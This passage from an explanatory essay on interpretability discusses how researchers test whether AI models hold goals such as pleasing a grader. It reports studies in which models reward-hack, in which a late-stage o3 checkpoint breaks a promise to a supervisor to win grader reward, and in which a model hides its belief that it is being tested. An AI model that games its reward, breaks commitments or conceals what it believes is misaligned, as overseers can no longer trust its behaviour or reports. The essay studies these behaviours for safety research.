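The three grades apply equally well to representations of other things, such as the colour of a mug. A test specific to goals can use Shah's criterion that a goal predicts what an agent does in new circumstances. A researcher can hold the supposed goal fixed, change the agent's beliefs, obstacles or available means, and see whether its behaviour adapts.

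The robot did badly on a simple test of this kind, in which Bhardwaj and colleagues swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object but kept the instruction the same. It picked up the named fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for the fruit's old position. Like some of the mice in the maze experiments, it was mostly heading for a location. The probe's R² of 0.95 did not reveal this, because the fruit and the location coincided in the recordings.

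A much more thorough test of this kind comes from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training teaches language models to seek the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. This is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, because a model whose goal is to help users and a model whose goal is a high score will both write good code if the grader rewards it.

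They therefore changed what models believed about the grader by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which stated that the grader prefers a certain style of code. The documents described only what the grader likes, never how AI models respond, so the models could not just copy behaviour from them. They chose this over the simpler method of putting the claim in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

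One belief is not enough. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and starts to write more of them, it may have inferred that users like them too. This happened in early experiments. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted them. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

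grader gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions if users prefer them)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and zero for one that just tends to write comprehensions.

The longer paper on the project, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tests this measure on models whose goals the researchers had chosen. They trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards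 the grader. Another version of gpt-oss-120b, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

They then applied the measure to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. In the most revealing test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish its task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

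| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The goal of doing what the grader rewards explains the late version's behaviour in both columns. A desire to finish tasks would explain only the first column, and a commitment to honesty only the second. A wish to defy the leadership would also explain both, but it should then have produced a large gap in the coding tests that set the leadership against users or EU law, and those tests did not show one. Højmark and colleagues also examined whether the late version was better at remembering the documents, along with several other explanations, and found that none accounted for the change.

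This is strong evidence of a goal, but it doesn't show whether the goal is final or instrumental. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it so that training does not change something else it cares about. Højmark and colleagues do not try to separate these possibilities, because both lead to the same behaviour while a grader is watching. One way to separate them might be to convince the model that a grader will score its answer but that the score can no longer affect anything. Only a model that wants approval for its own sake would then have a reason to keep pleasing the grader.

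The test uses behaviour alone, so it does not show whether the goal is a direction. There are signs of a relevant representation in a similar model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But an edit like this might remove what the model believes about the grader and leave its desire for approval untouched. Applying the edit to both copies in the belief experiment could tell these apart:

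| What the edit removes | Gap between the two copies | Can each copy still report what the grader prefers? |
|---|---|---|
| a habit of writing comprehensions | stays, unless both copies stop writing them | yes |
| beliefs about the grader | shrinks | no |
| the goal of pleasing the grader | shrinks | yes |

A direction that produced the third result on tasks unlike the ones it was derived from would be a much better candidate for a goal than one that only predicted or changed the style of code.

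### Translating activations into text

All of these methods require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Other tools translate activations into words, and some of them still rely on directions. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out concepts from a model's middle layers using one linear map per layer, so each word it can output has a fixed direction. An improved version from October 2026 discards parts of the data that give poor readings, but still produces one linear map per layer. A list of words such as "door", "alarm" and "want" would not show whether the door or the alarm was the model's goal.

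Natural language autoencoders do not have this restriction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model they want to study, one to describe an activation in text and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. They train the copies together with reinforcement learning to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The description can be several sentences long, so it can state who protects whom, or that the model wants one thing for the sake of another, even if the network has no separate direction for that combination.

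Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed the findings with other methods. Such tools do not require labelled examples of goals, which are hard to get.

The weakness is that the training rewards rebuilding the activations accurately and does not directly reward true descriptions. Suppose a model's goal accounts for 1% of the variation in its activations, and the subject and wording of the text account for most of the rest. The second copy can still rebuild 99% of the variation from a description that leaves out the goal, so training does little to make the first copy include the goal or get it right. The first copy is also a capable language model, so it may be able to guess a plausible goal from the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues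 found that descriptions became more informative during training, but an informative description can still be wrong about one important detail.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to read their activations directly. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that turn activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

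A description such as "the model wants the tests to pass" is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the model's beliefs or the means available to it. They can also test it with the second copy, which turns text back into activations. They could change the description to "the model wants the code to be correct", convert both versions into activations, and add the difference while the model works on problems with faulty tests. If the model then stopped cheating and looked for correct solutions by any available means, the edit would have changed its goal. The difference vector might vary from one activation to another, in which case researchers could read and rewrite the goal even though no single direction represented it.
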